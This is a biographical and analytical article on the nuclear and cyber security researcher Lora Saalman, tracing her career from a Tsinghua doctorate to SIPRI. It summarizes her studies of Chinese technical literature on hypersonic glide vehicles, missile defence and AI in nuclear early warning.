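# Lora Saalman: her career from a Tsinghua doctorate to research on nuclear stability at SIPRI

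## Who is Lora Saalman, and what took her to a doctorate at Tsinghua?

Lora Saalman is an American researcher who studies China's nuclear weapons, cyber capabilities and advanced conventional weapons, mainly as they affect India, Russia and the United States. She is an associate senior fellow at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies arms and conflict. She also belongs to the US National Academies' Committee on International Security and Arms Control, a group of scientists and former officials that holds discussions with experts from countries such as Russia and India. She received her doctorate from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2010. According to SIPRI's *Dr Lora Saalman*, she was the first American to earn a doctorate from Tsinghua's Department of International Relations, and she did all of the coursework in Chinese.

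Saalman went from the United States to Tsinghua for her doctorate, whereas Western analysts of this subject more usually attend an American graduate school. The National Academies' *Committee on International Security and Arms Control* includes biographies of two other China specialists. Jeffrey Lewis, who wrote two scholarly books on China's nuclear posture, has a PhD from the University of Maryland. Alastair Iain Johnston, who holds a chair in Chinese world affairs at Harvard, has one from the University of Michigan. Even people who start out in Beijing may leave for the doctorate. Tong Zhao, the subject of Georgia Tech's *Nunn School Distinguish Alumni Award Recipient Passion for Physics and International Security*, took a physics degree and a master's in international relations at Tsinghua, then went to Atlanta for his PhD.

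The difference matters because Chinese specialists conduct much of their debate about nuclear weapons in Chinese, and an analyst who cannot read it depends on what others choose to translate. Han, a reporter for the *South China Morning Post*, reported that witnesses at a hearing told a US congressional commission that the United States needs stronger Chinese expertise and language training. Saalman later based a good part of her work on Chinese technical papers.

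### From anthropology to export controls

Lora Saalman's first degree, from the University of Chicago in 1995, was in anthropology. She lived in China on and off from 1997, according to *Lora Saalman*, a biography from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Her biographies do not explain why she moved into arms control. By 2004 she had a master's degree in international policy studies from the Monterey Institute of International Studies, a graduate school in California, and a certificate in nonproliferation, the effort to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the missiles that carry them, from spreading to more countries.

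Monterey was a natural place to learn this because the school is home to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), which researches the spread of such weapons and trains people to work on it. Saalman was a research assistant there and at the school's Center for East Asian Studies. Through CNS she won a one-year fellowship at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The agency's checks, called safeguards, are meant to ensure that countries use nuclear material and technology for peaceful purposes, as Warburg explains in a student profile for the Monterey school. Saalman worked in the Division of Safeguards Information Technology, which, judging by its name, looks after the data and software behind the inspections.

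She was also a research associate in Washington at the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research and advocacy group that tracks the trade in parts and materials for weapons of mass destruction. It runs a database called the Risk Report and a website on Iran's weapons programmes, and since 1998 it has trained thousands of export control officials in some 40 countries.

In July 2005, the administration of George W. Bush announced an agreement on nuclear cooperation with India, which had built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Wisconsin Project's *Analysis* lists Saalman as one of three moderators of a roundtable that year on what US nuclear and missile cooperation with India would mean for Iran. One likely worry was that if Washington relaxed its rules for a friendly country, other governments could ask why the rules should bind them.

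Saalman was a visiting fellow at the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi. The foundation regularly studies China's military rise, and in a 2018 defence primer it put China first in any discussion of whether India can defend itself. So Saalman had worked among Indian analysts before she wrote about India's military from Beijing.

These accounts don't allow a precise chronology of Saalman's early posts before 2006, though the uncertainties don't change the outline. The EastWest Institute's *Lora Saalman*, a biography from a later employer, dates the Wisconsin Project, the New Delhi fellowship and a visiting fellowship at CNS in Washington all between 2003 and 2006. Some of this must have overlapped with her master's degree, and the 2005 roundtable places her at the Wisconsin Project in the second half of that year. Her year at the IAEA is undated. According to the EastWest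 Institute, she earned the IAEA fellowship while at CNS in Washington, whereas the Carnegie Endowment's *Lora Saalman* ties it to her time as a research assistant in Monterey. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Lora Saalman* calls her a "visiting fellow" at the agency, while the other biographies describe a fellowship she earned through CNS.

### The doctorate

Saalman lived in China continuously from 2006 to 2013. The National Academies date her Tsinghua doctorate to 2010. The biographies do not give her enrolment date, so the best estimate is that the doctorate took some or all of the four years from 2006. In April 2010 she joined the Beijing centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank.

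The programme she entered was new. Tsinghua University's *Introduction to Department of International Relations* traces its origins to a small teaching group in 1993, inside a department of philosophy and sociology. The education ministry approved master's and PhD programmes in international relations in 2003. The department dates only from December 2007, when Saalman had probably already begun. Its founding chair was Yan Xuetong, one of China's best-known scholars of international relations.

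This makes "first American" a narrower distinction than it may sound, because it covers only a doctoral programme that was seven years old when she finished, not the whole of a nearly century-old university. The claim also has only one source, since the biographies that make it repeat one another almost word for word, and she or her employers probably supplied the text. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but Tsinghua's own history of the department mentions successful overseas graduates without naming any.

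The coursework in Chinese is arguably the more telling fact. According to Tsinghua University's *Introduction*, the department launched a master's programme in English in 2010, which has since attracted students from over 80 countries. It came too late for Saalman, who had to follow seminars and write papers in Chinese, as her Chinese classmates did. Fewer foreigners may be doing so now. In The East is Read's *Yan Xuetong warns of insulation of International Relations discipline in China*, her department's founding chair regrets that China has had fewer foreign students and faculty in recent years.

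Tsinghua was also unusually strong in her subject. Li Bin, a physicist and professor of international relations there, had earlier directed the arms control division of the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, according to *LI Bin* (CISS, Tsinghua University). That institute is part of China's nuclear weapons complex. Pugwash's *Li Bin (China)* (2013) lists him as head of the university's Arms Control Program. Saalman's biographies do not name her supervisor, so it is unclear whether Li supervised her.

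She wrote her dissertation in Chinese as well. According to the Asan Institute, it examines how shifts in US and European export controls affected the military modernization of China and India.

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or know-how abroad. The government keeps a list of what needs a licence, and it can refuse one because of what the item is, who is buying it or what the buyer might do with it. These lists include weapons and "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products with a military use. Many countries draw on common lists. The Arms Control Association's *The International Arms Trade* describes those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states at the time of writing, and notes that China, though not a member, had fully or partly matched its own list to the group's munitions list.

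Dual-use goods cause most of the arguments. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can, with modifications, carry a warhead to another continent. Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, admitted that in trade with India, peaceful and weapons uses were "sometimes hard to separate" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Space Aid to India*).

Saalman had plenty of shifts to study in the years just before her doctorate. In July 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to closer cooperation on satellites and space launch, alongside their better-known nuclear agreement. The Arms Control Association (2005) index of its magazine's 2004 articles lists a September report that the European Union was considering lifting its arms embargo on China, which dated from 1989. The EU eventually kept the embargo, but in those years China and India each had reason to watch what the other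 might receive.

The effect of such a change is hard to predict. If a government grants more licences, the buyer's military may get better engines or electronics, and a rival may then speed up its own programmes. If the government refuses, the buyer may go without, buy from someone else or learn to make the part at home. SIPRI later published a study of Western export controls on China that has a chapter on how China adapted, covering its cooperation with other exporting countries and its attempts at self-reliance. A researcher therefore needs to know the seller's rules and the buyer's weapons programmes, and to read what the buyers write about both.

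Saalman got the first half of this from the Wisconsin Project, whose researchers had spent years tracing how foreign goods reached Indian weapons. The group's *Export Controls & Sanctions* describes export controls as "powerful means of inhibiting the spread" of the relevant technologies. Its list of writings on India includes a 1998 article on how US exports helped fuel the South Asian arms race. *In China We Trust?*, a report that appears in *Export Controls & Sanctions*, covers lower US controls on militarily useful goods. These studies tend to focus on suppliers and who let the goods through. Saalman's dissertation topic concerns the recipients, India and China, and Beijing was a better place than Washington to learn about China.

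Tsinghua gave her two prizes on graduation, the Outstanding PhD Graduate Award and the Outstanding Dissertation Award, Second Tier. Her later biographies usually leave out "Second Tier". According to the Lowy Institute, the dissertation was also nominated for an award at city and provincial level. She continued with its theme in *Three Dimensionality in Chinese Views on India and Space* (Saalman, 2011), which addresses how China sees India's military modernization.

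### The terms of her field

Most of Saalman's work since her doctorate concerns nuclear weapons that countries already have, and what might lead a government to use them. Its central idea is strategic stability, a situation in which no nuclear-armed country has reason to strike first or build up its arsenal. In July 2010, three months after joining Carnegie, she gave a talk on how Chinese experts had received the Nuclear Posture Review, the US government's periodic statement of its nuclear policy. The summary by the Carnegie Endowment (2010) defines stability more roughly, as a relationship in which neither country has a chance to wipe out the other's whole nuclear force, or an incentive to try. This definition leaves out the arms race.

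The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, called a second-strike capability, normally removes the incentive to strike first. An attacker gains little if the victim can still hit back.

A small arsenal makes it harder to guarantee retaliation after a first strike. Suppose, for illustration, that one country has 200 warheads and its rival has 1,500. A surprise attack that destroys 90% of the smaller arsenal leaves 20 warheads. If the rival's missile defences can stop 15 of those, five still get through, which is probably enough to deter anyone. But if the rival has learned where the smaller country hides its mobile missiles, and the attack destroys 99%, only two warheads are left and the same defences may well stop both. The larger country would still have 15 after losing the same share. The smaller country can therefore fear a first strike even if its rival isn't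 planning one, and it may respond by building more weapons or by preparing to launch at the first warning.

Something similar lay behind what Saalman heard in Beijing. For the 2010 talk she drew on more than twenty discussions with members of China's arms control establishment, and on Chinese media and journals. The United States then had about 1,500 deployed warheads and China an estimated several hundred, though China's arsenal has grown a good deal since. US officials wanted China to be more open about its forces to build trust. The Chinese experts wanted trust first, because they saw the demand for openness as a possible threat to a small force that relied on mobile missiles.

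This matters more because China has declared that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no first use. A government that keeps such a promise can use its nuclear weapons only after suffering a nuclear attack, so its deterrent depends entirely on the weapons that survive. Saalman recommended that the United States include no first use and limits on missile defence in its talks with China.

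She also recommended that the two sides clarify what they meant by "strategic stability". Saalman (2011) wrote in *U.S. Nuclear Posture Review* that the concept in China is closely tied to balance, and that between 2000 and 2003 Chinese discussion had focused on the imbalance between China, the United States and Russia. An American offer of "stability" could therefore sound like an offer to preserve the imbalance, and some of the Chinese experts she had interviewed for the 2010 talk suspected that it was. Other specialists had also noticed that the two sides could understand terms differently, and in 2008 Johnston had co-edited a Chinese-English glossary of nuclear security terms with the National Academies committee and a group of Chinese scientists.

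## Which posts did she hold between Beijing and the EastWest Institute?

Lora Saalman spent the first three years after her doctorate at the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy in Beijing, a joint venture of the Carnegie Endowment and her old university. According to the Asan Institute, she joined on a Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship. She then worked for a US Defense Department institute in Honolulu, for SIPRI in Stockholm and for the EastWest Institute, and developed a second speciality in cybersecurity during those years.

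### Beijing, 2010–2013

Much of Saalman's job in Beijing was organizing seminars. By the Carnegie Endowment's count, she organized seven series with over 50 events, more than one a month, for both younger and senior experts. The series covered arms control and China's relations with South Asia and Russia. As an adjunct professor at Tsinghua, she also taught courses in Chinese and English on China–India relations and regional diplomacy.

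Her main publication from these years grew out of a conference in June 2011, when the centre brought together more than 40 military, academic and scientific experts from China and India for two days of talks on nuclear doctrine. Carnegie describes it as one of the first conferences on nuclear relations between the two countries. That seems late, given that they fought a border war in 1962 and India tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Saalman argued that existing meetings between the two sides often avoided contentious subjects.

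China and India both have a policy of no first use and say they want only a small arsenal, but the experts did not simply accept each other's assurances. According to a Carnegie Endowment summary (2011), an Indian expert suggested that China might consider nuclear retaliation if someone attacked a nuclear facility with conventional weapons. A Chinese panellist replied that outsiders could verify China's pledge because it had a small arsenal and no tactical nuclear weapons (short-range weapons for the battlefield). The Indian expert alleged that China did have them, and asked why China was still diversifying its arsenal if the weapons were only for defence. India's pledge also had gaps. One Indian expert said the country could answer a biological or chemical attack with nuclear weapons, and another said its doctrine was still a draft.

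They also disagreed about how many nuclear weapons China had. An Indian analyst said China had nuclear weapons aimed at an estimated 60 Indian cities. A Chinese expert denied this and said that China had fewer than 100 nuclear weapons, none of them fitted to a missile or other delivery system. The Indian side estimated about 400. The difference matters for no first use because a country with fewer than 100 warheads in storage would have trouble striking first even if it wanted to, while 400 would leave more room for doubt. China does not publish a figure, so the experts could not settle the argument.

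India's missile defences raised a similar problem. India had designed them against Pakistan but wanted them to intercept missiles with ranges of up to 5,000 kilometres instead of 2,000. An Indian analyst conceded that this could mean India had begun to plan for Chinese missiles. Chinese delegates showed less interest in India's military build-up and urged India to settle its differences with Pakistan. The Indians saw China's support for Pakistan as a large part of the threat. Several Chinese delegates were surprised that Indians distrusted China's nuclear intentions at all.

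Saalman presented her first findings that July, alongside her Carnegie colleague Ashley Tellis. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), she counted ten areas in which China and India had similar approaches. She found the most agreement on civil nuclear energy, where the two countries could exchange views on safety and regulation after the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant that March. The experts had proposed joint declarations on no first use and a promise not to attack nuclear installations. They also suggested confidence-building measures, such as limits on missile defence and on missile launches and deployments, and a joint glossary of nuclear terms, like the Chinese–English one of 2008.

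Tellis was more pessimistic. He described China's attitude to India as "neglect, bordering on disdain", while China was a major concern in New Delhi. He also thought both countries' idea of minimal deterrence was flexible enough to allow rapid change if relations got worse. The exchanges in June tend to support his view on doctrine, since the two sides used the same words but still disagreed about what China possessed and what would trigger its use. Saalman acknowledged such differences, pointing out that Chinese experts often missed how closely India connected China with Pakistan, but she thought disagreements could also be a subject for joint studies.

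The conference led to a book, *The China–India Nuclear Crossroads* (Saalman, 2012), which she edited and translated. Its first ten chapters each pair a Chinese author with an Indian one, so readers can compare how the two write about the same subject. Saalman gave the chapter on no first use and minimum deterrence to Li Bin, the Tsinghua physicist, and Srikanth Kondapalli. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan and Yao Yunzhu wrote about missile defence. Later chapters cover the treaty banning nuclear tests, control of bomb material, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates its members' rules for nuclear exports. The last two are about nuclear energy and building confidence.

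The book's main argument is that China and India need a framework for cooperation to limit the effects of their security dilemma. In a security dilemma, one country arms itself for protection, its neighbour sees a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. The US–India civil nuclear deal is a good example. India wanted reactors and fuel, but some in China worried that the deal would help India enlarge its arsenal, because imported fuel for power stations could free Indian uranium for weapons.

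Carnegie, its publisher, advertised the volume as the first serious book on the subject by leading Chinese and Indian experts. Shen Dingli of Fudan University in Shanghai also called it a first attempt at a comprehensive comparison. At a discussion of the book in October 2012, the political scientist Gaurav Kampani compared the China–India nuclear relationship to the one between the United States and China (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). If the comparison holds, India doubts China's assurances much as China doubts those of the United States.

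A second event that month, the book's launch, discussed the Indian Ocean. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) noted that China worried about Indian ambitions to control the ocean, while Indian scholars worried about a "String of Pearls", a supposed chain of Chinese footholds in ports around it. Pakistan was starting to talk about countering India's nuclear forces at sea. Nuclear-armed submarines would later make these tensions harder to manage, because a submarine on patrol has to carry its missiles ready to fire, so a country can no longer reassure others by keeping its warheads in storage.

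### Honolulu, 2013–2016

In 2013 Saalman moved from a centre at a Chinese university to the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies (DKI APCSS) in Honolulu, where she became an associate professor. DKI APCSS is a US Department of Defense institute that opened in 1995 and supports the US military command for the region. Officers and civilian officials from the United States and the Asia-Pacific countries attend its short courses and workshops, and it regards the trust they build with one another as its most beneficial result. Saalman's biography at the Lowy Institute, which dates from these years, ends with a disclaimer that the views are hers and not the US government's.

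Saalman took up cybersecurity during this time. She trained at the SANS Institute, a company that teaches information security, in hacker tools, exploits (ways of using a software flaw to break in) and what to do after a break-in. She also took its introductory training on industrial control systems, the computers that run turbines, valves and pumps in places such as power stations. An intruder who gets into a power station's control system may be able to cut off the electricity. Policy analysts don't often take technical courses like these, and the training presumably helped her read reports on hacking incidents for herself.

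According to the EastWest Institute, her lectures and tabletop exercises covered cyberterrorism, crisis management, and intrusions into nuclear facilities, industry and government. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented crisis while the organizer feeds them new information. A hypothetical exercise might begin with operators at a nuclear power station finding malicious software in its control system. Without knowing who planted it, the participants have to decide whether to shut the reactor down and whether to accuse a neighbouring country. The organizer may then tell them that the neighbour's troops are moving towards the border.

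She also studied cross-domain deterrence, which means threatening to answer one kind of attack with another, such as a cyberattack with an air strike. Such threats are hard to make credible. The victim may not know for weeks who attacked, the two sides may disagree on what response would be proportionate, and a hacker who breaks into a military network to spy can leave much the same traces as one preparing to disable it.

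### Stockholm, 2016–2017

Saalman moved to SIPRI in 2016 as director of its China and Global Security Programme. Under her, the programme studied, among other subjects, China's approach to sanctions and North Korea's nuclear programme, Chinese views of the Ukraine crisis, and Asian responses to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's scheme for building infrastructure abroad. She also worked on deterrence in cyberspace and on how hypersonic glide vehicles affect nuclear deterrence.

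She still had access in China after her time at the Pentagon's institute. In November 2016 she spoke about deterrence in cyberspace at a seminar in Suzhou, and SIPRI lists Li Bin's former nuclear weapons institute among the sponsors. She also helped present the SIPRI Yearbook, an annual survey of armaments and conflict, at 18 universities, research centres and embassies in four Chinese cities. SIPRI reported that she held roundtables on cyberspace during the visits to Shanghai and Hangzhou.

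Her largest project as director was a study of China and Russia, with funding from the Japanese government. It started with a workshop in January 2017 that drew more than 70 participants, according to SIPRI's *Workshop on Russia and China and their impact on Asia and Europe*. *China–Russia Relations and Regional Dynamics* (Saalman, 2017), a collection of essays by 27 experts from 13 countries, followed two months later. Its main finding, as SIPRI's director, Dan Smith, summarized it in the preface, was that China and Russia were not forming an alliance and were still working out where their interests overlapped and clashed. They had begun to draw closer before the Ukraine crisis, so Western pressure was not the main cause.

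Saalman wrote two of the essays herself, one on cyberspace. For this essay, which SIPRI also published separately, she used 434 Chinese-language documents to find out what Chinese experts had learned from Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea and the fighting in Ukraine. She was interested in hybrid warfare, which mixes military force with propaganda, hacking and proxies.

The Chinese writers mostly saw the West as the attacker. More than a quarter of the documents dealt with outside propaganda and elections in Ukraine. One military engineer accused Western countries of waging "network warfare" there by manipulating public opinion, spying on government and military systems, and funding the opposition. Other authors wanted China to control online content more tightly and to be able to attack networks as well as defend them. Saalman concluded that China was likely to adapt Russia's methods, especially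 in cyberspace, although it had not used violence on Russia's scale.

She supported this with examples of hacking aimed at bodies whose findings could embarrass a government. In 2015 someone flooded the website of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague with traffic while it was hearing the Philippines' case against China over the South China Sea. The same year, hackers allegedly linked to Russia targeted the Dutch Safety Board, which was investigating the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine.

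The essay is more convincing about what Chinese experts thought than about what China did. Hackers everywhere send fraudulent emails to steal passwords, so the fact that Chinese and Russian groups both do it does not show that one learned from the other. Their similar targets are better evidence, but this evidence rests on a few cases. Saalman repeatedly writes "alleged" and acknowledges that it is hard to tell a government's hackers from patriotic volunteers.

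Her training in industrial systems shows in her account of the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity companies, which cut power to an estimated 225,000 people. The outage lasted only four hours, partly because the companies could fall back on analogue equipment. She thought similar attacks were likely in the Asia-Pacific, and that they were partly meant to cause confusion.

### The EastWest Institute, 2018–2021

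Saalman was still SIPRI's programme director on 30 June 2017, when she lectured on deterrence at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS 2017). She spent 2018 as vice-president for the Asia-Pacific programme of the EastWest Institute. John Edwin Mroz founded the institute in 1980 to arrange discreet talks between adversaries, often through former officials and scholars who could speak more freely than diplomats. During the Cold War, the institute hosted the first military-to-military dialogue between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

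In June 2018 the EastWest Institute established a network of fellows from 16 countries in the region her programme covered, including China, India, Pakistan and Micronesia. The fellows listed in *EWI Announces the Establishment of its Asia-Pacific Fellows Network* (2018) include a vice-president of Malaysia's cybersecurity agency and the finance chief of a development bank. The announcement does not mention Saalman, but she was probably involved as head of the programme. She also spoke to general audiences, addressing a lunchtime meeting that December on trade and tensions between China and the United States, according to the Kiwanis Club of Atlanta's *China-U.S. Trade and Tensions* (2018).

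Saalman's vice-presidency ended with the year, and EWI later called the Asia-Pacific programme "former". She stayed on as a senior fellow in its cyberspace programme and kept a part-time affiliation with SIPRI. In December 2020 she co-hosted an online workshop in both roles on nuclear problems in South Asia, with 13 speakers and over 60 participants (EastWest Institute, *Dr. Saalman Co-hosts SIPRI Workshop on Nuclear Challenges in South Asia*, 2020).

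EWI closed a few weeks later, on 31 January 2021. Its board blamed the pandemic, which had drawn money and attention away from international work. In its closing statement, published by the Atlantic Council (2021), the board divided the programmes among four other organizations. The cyberspace work went to Observer Research Foundation America, the Washington offshoot of the New Delhi think tank where Saalman had once been a visiting fellow.

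She continued her own cyber research at SIPRI. She wrote *Cyber Crossover and Its Escalatory Risks for Europe* (Saalman, Su and Saveleva Dovgal, 2023) with Larisa Saveleva Dovgal and Fei Su, who had been a research assistant on the 2016 Yearbook tour. The work received funding from the German foreign ministry. In September 2025 she attended the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing. *China Daily*, a state-run newspaper, reported her as saying that AI and cyberattacks were accelerating conflicts and leaving less time for communication. The newspaper gave more prominence to her praise for the forum.

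*China Daily* called her a senior researcher at SIPRI, which is close to her actual title, associate senior fellow. Some other biographies are years out of date. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still lists her as vice-president of the EastWest Institute's Asia-Pacific programme, but she held that job only in 2018 and the institute no longer exists. Carnegie still lists her as based in Honolulu.

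## What has she concluded about China's forces from Chinese technical papers?

Saalman wrote her main studies of Chinese weapons between 2014 and 2019, using much the same method throughout. She collected Chinese-language engineering and strategy papers on a technology, often hundreds or thousands of them, and sorted them by subject and by the university, company or military institute where the authors worked. She then looked at what the authors were trying to build or defeat, and how this changed over the years, to infer what the Chinese military wanted.

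Saalman explained in *Prompt Global Strike* in April 2014 that China's official defence white papers were getting shorter, and that technical journals gave a clearer view of where its military was heading. The authors' employers matter because a paper from the missile force's engineering college is probably better evidence of military plans than one from a civilian university. She noticed that technical institutes were taking in strategists, and that papers on engines or flight paths had begun to discuss what the weapons were for. Her conversations with Chinese military researchers gave her the same impression.

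The counts need careful interpretation because they depend on the search terms. For the 2014 paper, Saalman found more than 2,000 Chinese articles on missile defence, over 4,000 on boost-glide technology, over 7,000 on hypersonic technology and nearly 27,000 on precision guidance. She concluded that there was far more research on fast, accurate strike weapons than on missile defence. But many kinds of weapon use precision guidance, including missile defence interceptors, and her missile defence count stopped at 2011.

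Published papers may also not match what a military deploys. Engineers write about many projects that never become weapons, and the most sensitive work may never appear in a journal. If China keeps its defensive research more secret than its offensive research, a survey of journals will make the country look more aggressive than it is. A simple count of papers gives a master's thesis the same weight as a paper by a missile designer.

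### The American spear

Saalman's 2014 paper is about Conventional Prompt Global Strike (CPGS), the US plans for fast, long-range, non-nuclear precision strikes. US officials often described the aim as hitting a target anywhere in the world within an hour. Under George W. Bush, discussion was mostly about putting non-nuclear warheads on submarine-launched Trident missiles. Another country might mistake such a missile for a nuclear one and respond with nuclear weapons, so American interest shifted to hypersonic glide vehicles.

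A hypersonic glide vehicle is a weapon that separates from a rocket and glides to its target at more than five times the speed of sound. An ordinary ballistic warhead follows a predictable arc, so a defender can calculate where to send an interceptor. A glide vehicle can change course on the way, which makes that calculation unreliable.

The Chinese authors used the term CPGS for much more than the American programme, including the X-37B unmanned space plane, cruise missiles and projects that the United States had cancelled. After two failed tests of an American glider, the US agency in charge said it had no plans for a third. Two researchers at a Beijing engineering institute didn't believe this, writing that "abandonment is unlikely".

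Chinese analysts worried about Conventional Prompt Global Strike (CPGS) mainly in combination with missile defence. They called this pair of American systems *maodun*, the Chinese word for contradiction, which joins the characters for spear and shield. Together the two systems threatened China's ability to retaliate, and the analysts thought the United States was more likely to use CPGS because it was not nuclear.

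A conventional attack on China's nuclear weapons would also test its no-first-use policy, as an Indian expert had suggested at the 2011 conference. Saalman pointed out that Beijing would have to decide whether to treat such an attack as conventional, because of the weapon used, or as nuclear, because of the target.

She saw a second problem in China's own glide vehicle, which the US Defense Department called the WU-14 and which China first tested on 9 January 2014. If the vehicle could get past American defences, it would make China's retaliation more certain and so help strategic stability. But if Chinese planners applied to it the ideas about striking first that they attributed to the Americans, it would undermine stability. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) noted that outsiders knew very little about the programme. A US official had said that China's immediate goal was to deliver nuclear weapons,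 perhaps because the test used a liquid-fuelled rocket, a type that China then reserved for nuclear warheads.

The 2014 paper is better evidence of what Chinese experts feared than of what the United States could do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese experts writing about artificial intelligence (AI) also tended to overestimate American military capabilities and sometimes cited outdated projections. But a government may still build weapons against a threat it has overestimated, so Saalman wanted US–China talks to cover conventional weapons, cyberspace and space as well as nuclear forces.

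### Adding Russia

Saalman surveyed 1,675 Chinese texts for a SIPRI paper, *Factoring Russia into the US–Chinese Equation on Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* (Saalman, 2017), and found that 872 of them, or 52%, mentioned Russia. Most analysts had treated glide vehicles as a matter between the United States and China.

China had not said whether its glide vehicles would be nuclear or conventional, but Saalman thought it was moving towards a nuclear role like Russia's. Russia seemed to want nuclear glide vehicles, which could get through American missile defences, while the United States described its own as conventional. Saalman based her view on the Chinese technical studies, about a quarter of which concentrated on US missile defences and about half of which dealt with longer-range systems such as space planes. She disagreed with the many Western analysts who assumed that China's glide vehicles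 would be conventional weapons for keeping US forces out of a regional war. She made a similar case in *Calculus on Missile Defence and Hypersonic Glide* (Zhao and Saalman), a chapter written with Tong Zhao.

This inference is plausible but not very strong. Engineering papers commonly start with a survey of foreign programmes, so mentioning Russia doesn't mean treating it as a model. A conventional missile also has to get past defences if its target is an American base or aircraft carrier. Saalman thought it "more than mere coincidence" that China tested its glider days after a Russian test in April 2016, and that earlier Chinese tests had often followed American ones. But China ran seven tests in two years, so some were likely to be close in time to another country's.

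She was also interested in the phrase "rapid response", which appeared in roughly a quarter of the texts and in China's 2015 military white paper. Zhao had suggested that it might mean launch on warning, or firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Saalman thought it could just as easily refer to fast strike weapons, partly because of its place in a list in the white paper.

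Later evidence fits Zhao's reading better. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, cites a US Defense Department assessment that China now has radars and infrared satellites for this purpose. Saalman's reading could also be correct, since a country can want both.

Saalman worried that if China put nuclear warheads on glide vehicles, officers used to thinking of them as conventional weapons might be readier to fire them. Chinese authors wrote about glide vehicles as weapons to use, whereas Li Bin, the Tsinghua physicist, argued that countries do not generally intend to use nuclear weapons. Saalman did not expect China to accept a ban on testing, because its progress gave it leverage over the United States. She preferred talks among the three countries, with scenario exercises,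 as a step towards talks that would include others such as India and Japan.

Her later work on AI again compared China, Russia and the United States. The EastWest Institute's *The Impact of AI on Nuclear Deterrence* (2020) summarizes her article on how the three countries were adding AI to their forces. AI might help a weaker nuclear power catch up, but the weaker power may also fear that AI will increase the stronger one's lead.

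### Missed attacks and false alarms

A warning system can miss a real attack (a false negative) or raise an alarm when there is no attack (a false positive). Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) gives a Soviet false alarm of 1983 as an example of a false positive.

Reducing one kind of mistake often increases the other. Suppose a system scores every signal from 0 to 100 by how much it resembles a missile and sounds an alarm at anything above 80. It would miss a stealthy missile that scores 70. Lowering the threshold to 60 would catch the missile, but would also set off the alarm for a patch of sunlit cloud that scores 65. Better sensors or software can reduce both mistakes, which is one reason militaries are interested in AI.

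Saalman's "Fear of false negatives" appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 24 April 2018. Kania (2020) cites it in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* as part of the research behind her own study of China's nuclear command. According to Richter and Tom, Saalman analysed 904 Chinese technical texts on AI and found that their authors, unlike American military analysts, mostly wanted to solve the problem of false negatives. This finding fits the fears for a small arsenal that she heard in Beijing in 2010.

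The fear of losing missiles has persisted. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers worried that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles.

But Saalman told *The Diplomat*, a magazine on Asian affairs, in November 2018 that Chinese military planners also recognized the danger of a false alarm if someone fed false information into their systems. She said this was partly why China was pursuing quantum encryption, which uses quantum physics to protect messages. The EastWest Institute's *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China’s Nuclear Strategy* (2018) reproduces part of the interview.

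Richter and Tom found more examples. In 2021 a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated nuclear retaliation. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites, and three other experts proposed combining several scans to reduce them. These technical studies date from 2019 to 2021, after Saalman's article, so Chinese interest may have grown since then. Alternatively, her survey of papers on AI may have missed similar work in journals on radar and infrared sensors.

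Richter and Tom still think that China puts speed first. The US military requires two different kinds of sensor, typically a satellite and a radar, to confirm an attack independently. Chinese researchers often want to merge the data from many sensors into a single verdict, which is faster but can make it harder to see when one faulty sensor has caused an error. Richter and Tom infer from this, and from the lack of Chinese proposals for political safeguards, that China probably has no firm two-sensor rule. They admit that they are not very confident, because China keeps its launch procedures secret. Not all Chinese experts trust AI to process early-warning data, and according to the Jamestown Foundation they are still debating its weaknesses.

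Saalman said in an interview that she had seen relatively little in Chinese technical and strategic journals about keeping a human in the decision to launch. She then heard a Chinese speaker at the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing call this necessary. Engineers writing about algorithms have little reason to discuss who may order a launch, so the topic's absence from their papers is weak evidence of what the rules are.

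### Neural networks in glide vehicles

Saalman's chapter on China in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Saalman, 2019), a SIPRI volume she edited, deals with neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from data. The EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Contributes to White Paper on AI in China* (2019) describes her earlier piece for a white paper sponsored by the US Defense Department.

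A glide vehicle is hard to steer because heat, speed and changing air density alter how it responds to its controls. Engineers can't write exact equations for all these effects in advance. A neural network can estimate what the equations leave out, and the control system can then correct the vehicle's course during flight.

For the chapter, Saalman reviewed over 300 articles, building on a database of 3,000 Chinese papers on hypersonic weapons and AI. Universities, companies and military institutes often worked together, and one paper had a co-author at the University of Virginia. Only one article focused on improving ways to intercept glide vehicles, whereas a decade earlier, she wrote, Chinese technical articles had concentrated on countermeasures against such weapons. She concluded that China was shifting towards a more offensive stance, regardless of its official doctrine, and that its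 glide vehicles had strong potential to carry nuclear warheads.

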